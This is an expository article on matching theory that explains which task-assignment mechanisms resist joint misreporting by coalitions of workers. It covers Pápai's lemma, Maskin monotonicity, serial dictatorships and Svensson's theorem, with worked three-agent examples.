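# Group strategyproofness in task assignment: which matching mechanisms resist joint misreporting

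## Assigning tasks from reported preferences, and what counts as collusion

A manager must assign one task to each worker. The workers know which tasks they prefer but the manager does not, so each worker submits a ranking of the tasks. The manager then uses a rule that everyone knows in advance to assign the tasks based on these rankings. The economist Szilvia Pápai used this example in *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (2000), a paper on rules that workers cannot exploit by lying, alone or together.

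A rule is group strategyproof if no group of workers can benefit by agreeing to submit false lists. The property is studied in matching theory, the branch of economics that studies who should get what when prices don't decide it. Feng and Coreno (2026), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, mention houses, offices, school seats and tasks together because one model covers them all, so a theorem about houses usually applies to tasks too.

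### The model

In matching theory, an *agent* is anyone who reports preferences and receives a task. There are $n$ agents, numbered 1 to $n$, and at least as many tasks. An *assignment* gives each agent one task, and no two agents get the same task.

Agent $i$ has a ranking $R_i$ of all the tasks, from best to worst, without ties. The notation $x \, P_i \, y$ means that agent $i$ ranks task $x$ above task $y$, and $x \, R_i \, y$ means either $x \, P_i \, y$ or $x$ and $y$ are the same task. A *profile* $R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$ consists of one ranking for each agent. A *mechanism* $f$ is a rule that gives an assignment for every profile, and $f_i(R)$ is the task that agent $i$ receives when the agents report $R$.

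For questions about lying, a mechanism is a table with one assignment for each profile of reported lists, although most useful mechanisms are easiest to picture as step-by-step procedures. With three agents and three tasks, each agent can submit six different lists, so the table covers 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles.

Agents rank tasks rather than whole assignments, so an agent who receives task c in two different assignments is indifferent between them, whatever the other agents receive. *Non-bossiness* (Thomson 2014), a critical essay on a related property, points out that agents in such a model gain nothing from helping or spiting a colleague. Real colleagues can care about what happens to each other, and this difference starts to matter when agents can act as a group.

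When several agents want the same task, the mechanism has to favour one of them. Feng and Coreno start from the extreme case, in which two agents submit identical lists. They must still receive different tasks, so one of them prefers what the other got, and nothing in the lists can justify the difference. A common way to decide who gets a contested task is a *priority order*, a fixed ranking of the agents by their claim to it. The ranking can be based on seniority, waiting time or a lottery. All tasks may share one order, or each may have its own, as in *Stable Task Allocation in Multi-Agent Systems with Lexicographic Preferences* (2025), where each task has a strict ranking of the agents acceptable for it.

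That literature often describes a task as "preferring" one agent to another. This is a figure of speech for the task's priority order, which the manager knows, so only the agents can misreport. In much of matching theory, both sides report preferences. For example, *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (Mandal, 2023) studies a marriage market where men and women both submit rankings and either side may lie.

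An assignment is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible assignment makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An assignment can be inefficient even when no two agents want to swap, because three agents may all gain by passing their tasks round in a circle.

The manager can judge efficiency only by the reported lists. A mechanism may always pick an efficient assignment for the reported preferences and still produce a poor one if the reports are false. Thomson argues that misreporting matters because people choose a rule for its good properties, which it may not have when the information is false.

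### One agent misreporting

Agents can gain by lying under the following rule. The manager first gives each task to an agent who ranked it first, using the priority order if there are several. The remaining tasks go to the remaining agents by their second choices, and so on. Suppose Ann and Bert both rank the site visit first, Carl ranks the audit first, and Bert ranks the audit second. If Ann has priority for the site visit, she gets it, Carl gets the audit, and Bert is left with the filing. But if Bert has priority over Carl for the audit, he would have gotten it by ranking it first.

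A mechanism is *strategyproof* if this never happens: no single agent ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, there is no profile $R$, no agent $i$ and no false list $R'_i$ such that

$$f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) \; P_i \; f_i(R),$$

where $R_{-i}$ stands for the lists of all the other agents. The comparison uses $P_i$, the agent's true ranking. The lists in $R_{-i}$ may be honest or not. Since the condition covers every profile, it covers every combination of lists that the others could hand in, and an agent facing a strategyproof mechanism has no reason to guess what they will do.

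### Several agents misreporting

Strategyproofness does not rule out profitable agreements among agents to misreport their preferences. Mandal asks what use it would be to guarantee that no single agent can cheat if a few of them could cheat together.

A *coalition* is any set $S$ of agents, possibly just one, possibly all of them. Write $R'_S$ for the lists its members agree to hand in and $R_{-S}$ for everyone else's. A mechanism is *group strategyproof* if there is no profile $R$, no coalition $S$ and no set of lists $R'_S$ such that

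$$f_i(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; R_i \; f_i(R) \ \text{ for every } i \in S, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; P_j \; f_j(R) \ \text{ for some } j \in S.$$

So no coalition can misreport in a way that leaves every member at least as well off and makes at least one better off. This is the strong version. A mechanism is *weakly group strategyproof* if there is no $R$, $S$ and $R'_S$ such that

$$f_i(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; P_i \; f_i(R) \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

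A mechanism is weakly group strategyproof if no coalition can lie in a way that makes every member strictly better off. "Weakly" describes the protection rather than the lie, because the mechanism may still be open to joint lies that benefit only some members.

*Compatibility between Stability and Strategy-Proofness* (2023) sets out how the conditions are related. Group strategyproofness implies the weak version, because a joint lie that makes every member strictly better off also leaves none worse off and at least one better off. Both versions imply strategyproofness, since each reduces to it for a coalition of one. With three agents and three tasks, each true profile has 215 possible misreports. Strategyproofness concerns the 15 in which only one agent changes its list, while either group version concerns all 215.

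The versions differ in how they treat a member who neither gains nor loses. Suppose the manager always gives the audit to Ruth, a senior agent, and lets two juniors, Tom and Ines, take turns choosing between a site visit and a report. Both juniors want the site visit. Ines picks first if Ruth's reported list ranks the site visit above the report, and otherwise Tom does. This rule is strategyproof because Ruth gets the audit whatever she reports and neither junior can affect who picks first. It is also weakly group strategyproof, because Ruth can never strictly gain and the juniors can't change the order without her.

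Now say that Ruth truly ranks the report above the site visit, so Tom picks first and takes the visit. Ines asks Ruth for a favour. Ruth reverses the two tasks on her list, still gets the audit, and Ines gets the site visit. The coalition of Ruth and Ines has broken the strong version, at Tom's expense. Ines did not even have to lie. That is why the strong version must count honest beneficiaries as members of a coalition: Ruth lies and only Ines gains. (Economists call a mechanism *non-bossy* if no agent can change another's assignment while keeping its own, and this one plainly is not.)

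The example adapts a rule that Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein published in 1981, in which one agent's preferences decide which of two others receives everything. Thomson, who discusses it, points out that under a strategyproof mechanism such favours carry no risk for either agent. The agent who lies receives the same thing either way, and the agent who benefits only has to tell the truth, which is that agent's best policy anyway. This is an important argument for the strong version.

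Mandal instead requires every member of the coalition to gain strictly, because this "leaves no doubt regarding the incentives for each member of the coalition" to take part. Within the model he has a point, since Ruth gains nothing by helping, but she loses nothing either. Whether she helps depends on things the model omits, such as friendship or the hope of a favour in return, and Thomson notes that any allocation takes place in a broader setting where compensation is often possible. The strong version therefore looks like the right test among colleagues who see each other every day, though the weak version is easier to defend among strangers who cannot repay one another.

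This problem hardly arises in voting. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, remark that the choice between strong and weak notions matters little when all agents have strict preferences over one common outcome, but becomes essential with private goods. This is because a lie that changes the winner of an election makes everyone in the coalition either better or worse off, whereas in task assignment a lie can change other agents' tasks without changing the liar's own.

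### One name, two properties

Authors use "group strategy-proof" for either the weak or the strong version, so readers have to check each paper's definition. Hatfield and Kojima (2009), in a much-cited result on matching doctors to hospitals, mean the weak version, in which no group of doctors can make each of its members strictly better off. Mandal and *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* (2025) also use the weak version. Feng and Coreno mean the strong version, as does *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020), which adds that many writers call it "strong group strategy-proofness". Some recent work specifies "weakly", as *A Weakly Group Strategy-Proof and Pareto-Stable Matching Mechanism with Two-Sided Indifferences* (2026) does in its title.

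Confusing the two definitions can make true statements look contradictory. According to Mandal, deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised in 1962, is group strategyproof for the side that makes the proposals. In *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism*, Hirata and Kasuya (2026) describe both definitions as standard and adopt the weaker. They note that deferred acceptance meets the stronger definition only in highly special cases. Both statements are correct, because Mandal's holds under the weaker definition. Below, "group strategyproof" without a qualifier always means the strong version.

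### What a coalition may do

The definition lets a coalition agree only on the lists its members submit. They must keep the tasks the mechanism assigns them and may not swap them or pay one another, so a mechanism that resists every joint misreport may still be open to such side deals. Thomson's practical reason for treating misreports and side deals separately is that nobody can prove a list was false, whereas a manager can in principle watch for transfers and punish them.

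The definition otherwise places few limits on the coalition. A mechanism fails if a joint lie would benefit the coalition at just one preference profile, even if its members would need to know everyone else's list to find it. The coalition can also be any size. Thomson doubts that this much protection is usually necessary, because larger groups find it harder to spot a beneficial lie, agree on one that all members think fair, and carry it out without fear of betrayal. He regards robustness against pairs, such as Ruth and Ines, as the natural first requirement.

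### Three agents and three tasks

One small instance is enough to compare the main mechanisms. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are to do tasks a, b and c. These are their true rankings:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 | a | c | b |

Some mechanisms also need priority orders, and each task has its own:

| Task | Highest priority | Next | Lowest |
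|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Agents 2 and 3 both rank task a first, but agent 1 has the highest priority for it. Agent 1 prefers task b, for which agent 2 has the highest priority. Every agent has the highest priority for the task it ranks second.

Only six assignments are possible, and three of them are Pareto efficient. The table gives each agent's task, with its place in that agent's true ranking:

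| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (1st) | a (1st) | c (2nd) | yes |
| b (1st) | c (3rd) | a (1st) | yes |
| c (3rd) | b (2nd) | a (1st) | yes |
| a (2nd) | b (2nd) | c (2nd) | no |
| c (3rd) | a (1st) | b (3rd) | no |
| a (2nd) | c (3rd) | b (3rd) | no |

The fourth row gives every agent its second choice, and each task goes to the agent with the highest priority for it. The assignment is still inefficient, because agents 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping a and b, which gives the first row. Agent 3 does c in both rows, so by its own ranking it is indifferent between them.

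## What resisting a coalition amounts to

Checking a mechanism directly against the definition of group strategyproofness is feasible only for the smallest cases. Three agents and three tasks require 46,440 comparisons. With five agents and five tasks, there are almost 25 billion profiles, each with almost 25 billion joint misreports.

Pápai found a way round this in her 2000 paper. She proved that when agents rank tasks strictly and receive one each, the group strategyproof mechanisms are exactly those that are both strategyproof and non-bossy. In symbols, non-bossiness means that for every profile $R$, every agent $i$ and every list $R'_i$,

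$$f(R'_i, R_{-i}) \neq f(R) \implies f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) \neq f_i(R).$$

Strategyproofness and non-bossiness both concern one agent changing its list while all the other lists stay the same. For that reason, Pycia and Ünver (2017) call them "noncooperative" properties in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*.

### Pápai's lemma

One half of the lemma has a short proof. Group strategyproofness implies strategyproofness, so only non-bossiness needs an argument. Suppose agent $i$ could change agent $j$'s task by submitting a different ranking, while keeping its own task. Rankings are strict, so $j$ prefers one of the two tasks. At the profile where $j$ gets the worse one, $i$ can switch to the other ranking. This violates group strategyproofness, because $j$ gains and $i$ loses nothing.

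For the other half, it helps to think of strategyproofness in terms of menus. With everyone else's lists fixed, agent $i$'s menu is the set of tasks it could get by submitting one list or another, so the menu does not depend on the list it actually submits. Under a strategyproof mechanism, agent $i$ always gets the task on its menu that its own list ranks highest. If it got anything else, an agent who truly had that ranking would gain by submitting a different list. Joseph Root and David Ahn use this description in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* and credit it to a 1983 paper by Salvador Barberà.

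Now take a strategyproof and non-bossy mechanism, and suppose that a coalition $S$ submits the false lists $R'_S$. Let $x_i$ be the task that member $i$ gets when everyone in the coalition is truthful, and $y_i$ the task it gets after the joint lie. Suppose that every member does at least as well by lying, so $y_i \, R_i \, x_i$ for all of them. The proof shows that the lie changed nothing, and it uses an invented list $R^*_i$ for each member, with $y_i$ first, $x_i$ second and the rest in any order. (If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the same task, it simply goes first.)

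When one coalition member replaces $R_i$ with $R^*_i$ at the true profile, its menu does not change. The best task on that menu according to $R_i$ is $x_i$. If $y_i$ differs from $x_i$, then $R_i$ ranks $y_i$ above $x_i$, so $y_i$ cannot be on the menu. $R^*_i$ ranks no other task above $x_i$, so the member still gets $x_i$. By non-bossiness, everyone else's task also stays the same. The same argument applies as each remaining member switches in turn, so once the whole coalition has switched to its invented lists, the assignment is still the one that truthful reports produce.

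Next, starting from the misreported profile, the members replace $R'_i$ with $R^*_i$, again one at a time. Each member's $y_i$ is on the member's menu and ranks first under $R^*_i$, so the member keeps $y_i$, and by non-bossiness nobody else's task changes. After all members have switched, the assignment is still the one the misreports produced.

Both walks end at the same profile, where every member of $S$ reports $R^*_i$ and everyone else keeps their original report. A mechanism gives only one assignment per profile, so truthful reporting and the joint misreport lead to the same assignment, and no member of the coalition gains.

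The rule in which Ruth always gets the audit is strategyproof but bossy, so the argument must fail for it. Ruth's invented list puts the audit first and the other two tasks in some order. Whichever order that is, it reverses the site visit and the report compared with either her true list or her false one. When she switches between that list and the invented one, she keeps the audit, but Tom and Ines trade tasks.

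A mechanism can also be non-bossy without being strategyproof. An example is the rule that fills first choices before second choices. Bert could have gotten the audit by lying under this rule, but no agent can change another agent's task without changing its own. A request that the manager turns down doesn't affect anyone else's task, and if an agent can get the same task by asking for it a round later, nobody else asked for it in the meantime.

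The lemma saves a lot of checking. With five agents and five tasks, it leaves 595 one-agent changes to examine at each profile. It is even more useful for procedures that nobody could write out as a table, because one can go through the steps and check whether an agent can improve its own task by lying, and whether its list can affect other agents except through the task it takes. This requires no theory of how coalitions form or hold together.

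It also shows that if a strategyproof mechanism is not group strategyproof, then at some profile an agent can help another by misreporting, without becoming worse off. Thomson's point that such help is riskless therefore applies to every strategyproof mechanism that fails the strong version, not just to specially built examples like Ruth's.

The proof relies on agents having strict rankings and caring only about their own tasks, and the equivalence can fail when agents may report ties. The proof doesn't use the fact that two agents cannot share a task, so Root and Ahn prove the lemma for any constraint on which assignments are feasible. The mechanism must, however, accept the invented lists $R^*_i$. If a manager allowed only certain rankings, there might be no profile where the two walks meet, although Samson Alva showed in 2017 that the equivalence still holds for a broad class of restricted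 preferences.

### Maskin monotonicity

Group strategyproofness is also equivalent to Maskin monotonicity, a single condition on how the assignment responds when preferences change. The condition is named after the economist Eric Maskin, who studied which goals a planner can achieve when agents act strategically.

A profile $R'$ is a *monotonic transformation* of a profile $R$ at the assignment $f(R)$ if, for each agent $i$, every task above $f_i(R)$ in the agent's new list was already above it in the old one. The assigned task may move up the agent's list, but no task may move from below it to above it. A mechanism $f$ is *Maskin monotonic* if $f(R') = f(R)$ whenever $R'$ is a monotonic transformation of $R$ at $f(R)$.

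Suppose that in the example with tasks a, b and c, a Maskin monotonic mechanism gives b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3 when everyone is truthful. Agents 1 and 2 get their first choices, so the assignment must stay the same if they reorder their other two tasks, which allows two lists for each. Agent 3 ranks a first, c second and b third, and the assignment must stay the same if it reports any list with c above b. There are three such lists: acb, cab and cba. The assignment is therefore the same at 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 profiles, so fixing it at one of the 216 possible profiles fixes it at eleven others.

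Ruth's rule fails this test. When she reverses the site visit and the report, no task moves above the audit on her list and the other lists do not change, yet Tom and Ines swap tasks.

The equivalence follows from the same reasoning as the lemma. Suppose a mechanism is strategyproof and non-bossy, and let the agents switch to a monotonic transformation one at a time. Each agent's task was the best on its menu, and no other task has overtaken it, so it is still the best and the agent keeps it. By non-bossiness, the other agents keep their tasks too. Conversely, suppose a mechanism is Maskin monotonic and a coalition's lie leaves no member worse off. The profile of invented lists $R^*_i$ is a monotonic transformation of the true profile at the truthful assignment, and of the misreported profile at the assignment after the lie. The mechanism must therefore give all three profiles the same assignment.

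Takamiya proved this equivalence in 2001 for a smaller class of assignment problems, and Pycia and Ünver note that his proof extends to their general model. According to Root and Ahn, the idea goes back to Muller and Satterthwaite's work on voting, and Takamiya gave a general version in 2003 that covers any assignment of indivisible goods in which agents care only about the goods they receive.

Maskin monotonicity is often the easiest form to use in proofs because it is a single condition, stated without reference to lying. Managers will probably find it easier to check a procedure for "no profitable lies and no free favours".

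Group strategyproofness also implies a form of efficiency, because all the agents together are a coalition. In the earlier inefficient assignment, every agent gets its second choice, and agents 1 and 2 could both improve by swapping. If a group strategyproof mechanism produces the swapped assignment at some profile, it cannot produce the inefficient one at the true profile. Otherwise all three agents could submit the lists that lead to the swap, which would benefit agents 1 and 2 and leave agent 3 with c. Root and Ahn state the general result that a group strategyproof mechanism is Pareto efficient among the assignments it can produce.

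That last qualification matters because a manager who ignores all the lists and always hands out the same tasks has a group strategyproof mechanism, since lying cannot change the outcome, but the assignment may be terrible. The weak version does not rule out the inefficient assignment even when the mechanism can produce the better one, because agent 3 gains nothing from the swap above.

### Why pairs are enough

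By Pápai's lemma, if a mechanism is not group strategyproof, either an agent can gain by lying alone, or an agent can change someone else's task without changing its own, in which case those two agents can collude. So if no single agent or pair can ever gain, no larger coalition can either. Pápai proved this for the assignment of single tasks, and Alva extended it to a much wider range of preferences.

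Thomson views robustness against pairs as the natural first requirement. For the strong version of group strategyproofness, a manager who meets this requirement is also protected against joint misreporting by larger groups.

The result applies to a mechanism across all profiles, and a large coalition may still be able to gain at a profile where no pair can. Suppose Lena, Max and Nora normally get tasks a, b and c. The only exception is when they rank b, c and a first, respectively, in which case each gets that first choice. Their true lists are as follows:

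| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | c | b | a |
| Max | a | c | b |
| Nora | b | a | c |

If Lena, Max and Nora are truthful, each gets their last choice. No single agent or pair can change this, but if all three lie, each gets their second choice. The weakness that a pair or single agent can exploit appears at a neighbouring profile. If Max truly ranks c first and Nora truly ranks a first, Lena can get b instead of a by lying on her own. A manager who tested only the lists agents submitted this year could miss the problem.

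Root and Ahn study mechanisms with many agents by fixing the lists of all but two and looking at the smaller mechanism that those two face. With two agents and three tasks, exactly eight mechanisms are both strategyproof and Pareto efficient. Each specifies, for every task, which agent gets it when both rank it first. The other agent then gets its favourite remaining task. With more agents, a mechanism is group strategyproof and Pareto efficient if and only if every pair always faces a mechanism of this general kind, restricted to the tasks that the other agents' lists leave open to them.

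### When strategyproofness already gives the weak version

Ruth's rule is bossy and still weakly group strategyproof, so weak group strategyproofness does not require non-bossiness, but it does require more than strategyproofness. Suppose Vera must inspect a site and Otto must make a delivery, and each can go early or late. The manager sends Vera early if Otto's list ranks the early delivery above the late one, and sends Otto early if Vera's list ranks the early inspection above the late one. Neither worker's list affects their own assignment, so the rule is strategyproof. If Vera wants to go early and Otto wants to go late, truthful lists send Vera late and Otto early. If both lie, both get what they want.

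Here each agent can help the other, whereas Tom and Ines cannot return Ruth's favour within the mechanism. Three agents could also help one another in a circle, with each one's list deciding the next one's hours. All three could then gain by lying together, but no pair could make both its members strictly better off, because one of them always depends on the agent outside the pair. Checking only pairs is therefore not enough for the weak version.

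Barberà, Berga and Moreno have studied when strategyproofness implies weak group strategyproofness. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010) gives their first general answer, a condition on preferences called *sequential inclusion*, for decisions with one common outcome, such as the hour of a meeting. For two outcomes $y$ and $z$, consider the agents who prefer $y$ to $z$. Write $i \succsim j$ if every outcome that $i$ likes no better than $z$ is worse than $y$ for $j$. A preference profile satisfies sequential inclusion if, for every $y$ and $z$, this relation compares any two of these agents and contains no cycles. If every possible profile satisfies it, then every strategyproof rule is weakly group strategyproof.

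The proof switches the members of a lying coalition from truth to lie one at a time. Suppose the truth leads to $z$ and the joint lie leads to $y$, which every member prefers. By sequential inclusion, some member $i$ satisfies $i \succsim j$ for every other member $j$. This member switches first. By strategyproofness, $i$ likes the new outcome no more than $z$, so every member who is still truthful likes it less than $y$. The same argument then applies with the new outcome in place of $z$. Eventually only one truthful member is left. It likes the current outcome less than $y$, and switching to its lie produces $y$, so it gains by lying alone, which strategyproofness rules out.

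The condition holds when each agent has a best hour for the meeting and likes other hours less the further they are from it. It fails in many richer settings. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, three voters vote on each of three candidates separately, and everyone with at least two votes is elected. Each voter approves of a different pair, so all three candidates are elected, although every voter would rather elect nobody than all three. This rule is strategyproof for the preferences in question, but the voters would all be better off if they agreed to vote against everyone.

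Even where the theorem applies, the strong version does not follow. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, study rules that choose between two outcomes, for which strategyproofness and the weak version are always equivalent. In one of their examples, a single agent decides between $x$ and $y$, and reporting indifference selects $x$. If the agent is indifferent, it can report a preference for $y$ to help a friend who prefers $y$. The step-by-step proof does not rule this out, because the agent who changes the outcome neither gains nor loses.

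Barberà and colleagues also examine an intermediate definition, under which every member of the coalition must actually lie. Ruth and Ines don't meet it as things stand, because Ines tells the truth, but they would if Ines made a harmless change somewhere in her list, which she could easily do. For rules with two possible outcomes, Barberà and colleagues prove that the intermediate and strong definitions are equivalent as long as each agent has enough different rankings to choose from.

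Task assignment falls outside the 2010 theorem because agents care only about their own tasks and so are indifferent among many whole assignments. The case of Vera and Otto shows that strategyproofness alone is not enough to resist coalitions, so the three economists added conditions on the mechanism. Barberà's *Group strategy-proofness in private good economies without money* began from three well-known rules that resist groups as well as individuals in suitable settings. These are deferred acceptance, trading cycles and the uniform rule, which divides something like hours of work among agents who each have an ideal share. *Group Strategy-Proofness in Private Good Economies*, by Berga, Moreno and Barberà (2016), extended the explanation to cost sharing and auctions.

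Their two conditions on the mechanism, *respectfulness* and *joint monotonicity*, have roughly these meanings in task assignment. A mechanism is respectful if no one else's task changes when an agent reorders the tasks it ranks above its assigned task, or those it ranks below, without moving any task from one group to the other. This is much weaker than non-bossiness. Joint monotonicity means that if several agents each move their assigned task to the top of their lists, they all still get it.

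A version of Pápai's proof works under these conditions. Suppose a joint lie gives every member a task $y_i$ that it strictly prefers to its truthful task $x_i$. Now let each member submit its true list with $y_i$ moved to the top. If the members switch to these lists from the lie, joint monotonicity gives each of them $y_i$. If they switch from their true lists, each member only reorders the tasks above $x_i$, because $y_i$ was already above it. By strategyproofness the member still gets $x_i$, and by respectfulness nobody else is affected. The same profile would then give each member both $y_i$ and $x_i$, which is impossible.

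This argument requires every member of the coalition to gain strictly. If a member gets the same task $x_i$ either way, moving $x_i$ to the top of that member's ranking places it above tasks that were previously ranked higher. Respectfulness does not cover such a change, and the other agents' tasks may shift. Deferred acceptance is bossy in this way, so it can satisfy the weak version and fail the strong one.

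Researchers have repeatedly found similar equivalences. Mandal establishes one in the marriage market for mechanisms that always produce stable matchings, in which no man and woman both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Important exceptions include the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, a well-known family that uses payments.

Respectfulness and joint monotonicity are sufficient for weak group strategyproofness but not necessary. Ruth's rule is not respectful, since she can affect Tom and Ines by reordering two tasks below her own, but it is weakly group strategyproof. *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies: Revisited* offers different sufficient conditions, based on a new interpretation of bossiness. These cover every rule that the 2016 paper considers, along with a well-known family of priority rules that its conditions miss.

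## Choosing in turn

In a *serial dictatorship*, the agents choose one after another in an order that the manager fixes in advance. The first agent gets the task at the top of its list, the next gets its favourite among the remaining tasks, and so on. If $\pi_k$ is the agent in place $k$ and $O$ is the set of tasks, then

$$f_{\pi_k}(R) = \text{the task that } R_{\pi_k} \text{ ranks highest in } O \setminus \{f_{\pi_1}(R), \dots, f_{\pi_{k-1}}(R)\}.$$

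Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources*, trace the mechanism behind Ruth's rule to Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's 1981 work. It is called a serial dictatorship only because each agent decides alone when its turn comes. *Justified Fairness in House Allocation Problems* (Coreno and Feng, 2024), later revised as *Breaking Ties among Equals*, gives public housing queues as an everyday example.

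In the example with tasks a, b and c, the order 1, 2, 3 gives agents 1, 2 and 3 tasks b, a and c respectively. The order 1, 3, 2 gives them b, c and a, and the order 3, 2, 1 gives them c, b and a. The other three orders repeat these results, so the six orders produce exactly the three efficient assignments. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1998 that, whatever the lists, every efficient assignment results from some order. But if a manager reads the lists before picking the order, agents could lie to get a better place.

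### Why coalitions gain nothing

An agent chooses from the tasks that earlier agents did not take. Its own list cannot change which tasks those are, so the mechanism is strategyproof. Its list affects later agents only through the task it takes, so the mechanism is also non-bossy. By Pápai's lemma, these two properties make the mechanism group strategyproof.

Group strategyproofness can also be proved directly. Suppose a coalition lies and no member ends up worse off. The member who chooses earliest faces the same tasks as it would if everyone were honest, because nobody before it has changed their list. Honesty would get it the best of these tasks, so if its ranking has no ties and it is no worse off, it must get the same task by lying. The agents after it then face the same tasks as they would under honesty and make the same choices, until the next member's turn, when the same reasoning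 applies. By the end of the order, nobody's task has changed.

This argument still works if the manager does not fix the whole order in advance. In a *sequential dictatorship*, the first chooser is fixed, but the next one may depend on who has taken which task so far. For example, agent 1 might choose first, followed by agent 3 if agent 1 takes b and by agent 2 otherwise. With the true lists, agent 1 takes b, agent 3 takes a and agent 2 gets c, its last choice. Agent 2 would be better off if agent 1 took c, because agent 2 could then choose next and take a. But agent 1 would then get its last choice instead of its first, so the two have no joint lie that helps one without hurting the other.

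With two agents, every sequential dictatorship is serial, since only one agent remains after the first choice. With three agents and three tasks, six of the 24 sequential dictatorships are serial.

### A small change that invites collusion

Now suppose the manager uses more than agent 1's pick to decide who chooses next. Agent 1 still chooses first, but if it ranks a second, agent 3 chooses next, and otherwise agent 2 does. Agent 1's true ranking is b, a, c, so agent 3 takes a and agent 2 gets c. If agent 1 instead reports b, c, a, it still gets b, but agent 2 now takes a and agent 3 gets c. The misreport moves agent 2 from its last choice to its first and leaves agent 1 no worse off.

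The table compares this rule with the other two. Each entry lists the tasks of agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Rule for the next chooser | Agent 1 reports b, a, c (true) | Agent 1 reports b, c, a |
|---|---|---|
| Always agent 2 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| Agent 3 if agent 1 takes b, otherwise agent 2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Agent 3 if agent 1 ranks a second, otherwise agent 2 | b, c, a | b, a, c |

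The third rule is strategyproof, because agent 1 always gets its favourite task and the other two cannot influence who goes next. It is also Pareto efficient for the reported lists, since at every profile it gives the result of some serial dictatorship. Ruth's rule can be faulted for giving her the audit whether or not she wants it. The third rule avoids that inefficiency, but a pair can still collude under it.

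In a sequential dictatorship, agent 1 can change who goes next only by taking a task it likes less. Under the last rule, it can do so by changing a part of its list that doesn't affect its own task. A manager can prevent this by having the agents come in one at a time and name a task. The manager then never learns agent 1's second choice and can base the order only on the picks.

### Svensson's theorem

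Whether other mechanisms also resist coalitions depends on whether the manager may treat some tasks differently from others. A mechanism is *neutral* if renaming the tasks only renames the result. Formally, let $\sigma$ be a renaming, which turns each task $x$ into $\sigma(x)$, and let $R^\sigma$ be the profile in which every agent puts $\sigma(x)$ where $R$ has $x$. Neutrality requires that for every agent $i$, profile $R$ and renaming $\sigma$,

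$$f_i(R^\sigma) = \sigma(f_i(R)).$$

Serial dictatorships are neutral because the order of agents does not depend on the tasks. The sequential dictatorship in the table is not neutral. If everyone reports b, a, c, agent 1 gets b, agent 3 gets a and agent 2 gets c. If we swap the names of a and b, everyone reports a, b, c, and a neutral mechanism would give b to agent 3. In the table's mechanism, agent 2 gets b instead, because agent 2 chooses second when agent 1 takes a.

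Svensson (1999) proved in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods* that a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. By Pápai's lemma, serial dictatorships are therefore the only neutral mechanisms that are group strategyproof.

Coreno and Feng give a short proof of a closely related result, and the same idea works here. Start with the profiles in which all agents submit the same list. Suppose that when everyone reports a, b, c, agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c. Any other common list is this one with the tasks renamed. By neutrality, agent 1 therefore gets the top task on every common list, agent 2 the next and agent 3 the last, which gives the order 1, 2, 3. (With more tasks than agents, one must also check that the mechanism never skips a task on the common list. It doesn't, because a neutral mechanism can produce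 every assignment, and a group strategyproof mechanism is efficient among those it can produce.)

The remaining step is to show that the mechanism follows this order at every other profile too. At the true profile in the example, the order 1, 2, 3 leads to the picks b, a and c. If every agent reports a common list that ranks the tasks in the order they were picked, b, a, c, the mechanism gives b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3. When the agents return to their true lists, agent 1's list stays the same, agent 2 moves a to the top, and agent 3 reports a, c, b, which moves c above b. No task has overtaken an agent's assigned task in that agent's list, so this is a monotonic transformation, and by Maskin monotonicity the assignment stays the same.

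The same construction works for any profile. In a serial dictatorship, an agent can prefer another task to its own only if an earlier agent took that task, and the common list ranks every task taken earlier above the agent's own.

Pycia and Ünver (2017) obtain the theorem as a corollary of their description of all mechanisms that are both group strategyproof and efficient.

The theorem fails without non-bossiness. Suppose agents 1 and 2 choose first, in that order, and agent 3 goes before agent 4 only if agents 1 and 2 submitted identical lists. This rule is neutral, strategyproof and efficient, but agent 2 can often help agent 4 by reordering tasks near the bottom of its own list. Svensson constructed a mechanism with the same properties.

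Pycia and Ünver (2022) describe neutrality as a demand for simplicity, meaning that the mechanism can be specified without mentioning any particular task. This is reasonable when the tasks are similar shifts, but much less so if the only certified electrician should have first claim on the wiring job.

The theorem also assumes that every agent must take a task. Pycia and Ünver show that if agents may refuse, slightly more mechanisms are neutral and group strategyproof, even among those that never impose an unwanted task and never leave a task idle that someone would prefer to their own outcome. The next chooser may then depend on which earlier agents declined, but not on which tasks the others took. For instance, agent 2 might go next if agent 1 takes a task and agent 3 if agent 1 declines. This rule is still neutral because renaming the tasks can't turn a refusal into an acceptance. The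 order may not depend on how agent 1 ranked the tasks it refused, because agent 1 could then misreport that ranking to help another agent without changing its own outcome, as in the earlier rule that depended on its second choice.

### Agents with identical lists

Coreno and Feng reach the same mechanisms from a condition on agents instead of tasks. Their condition is that when two agents have identical lists, the one who comes earlier in a fixed order always gets the better task. It doesn't limit how the manager treats two agents whose lists differ, even slightly.

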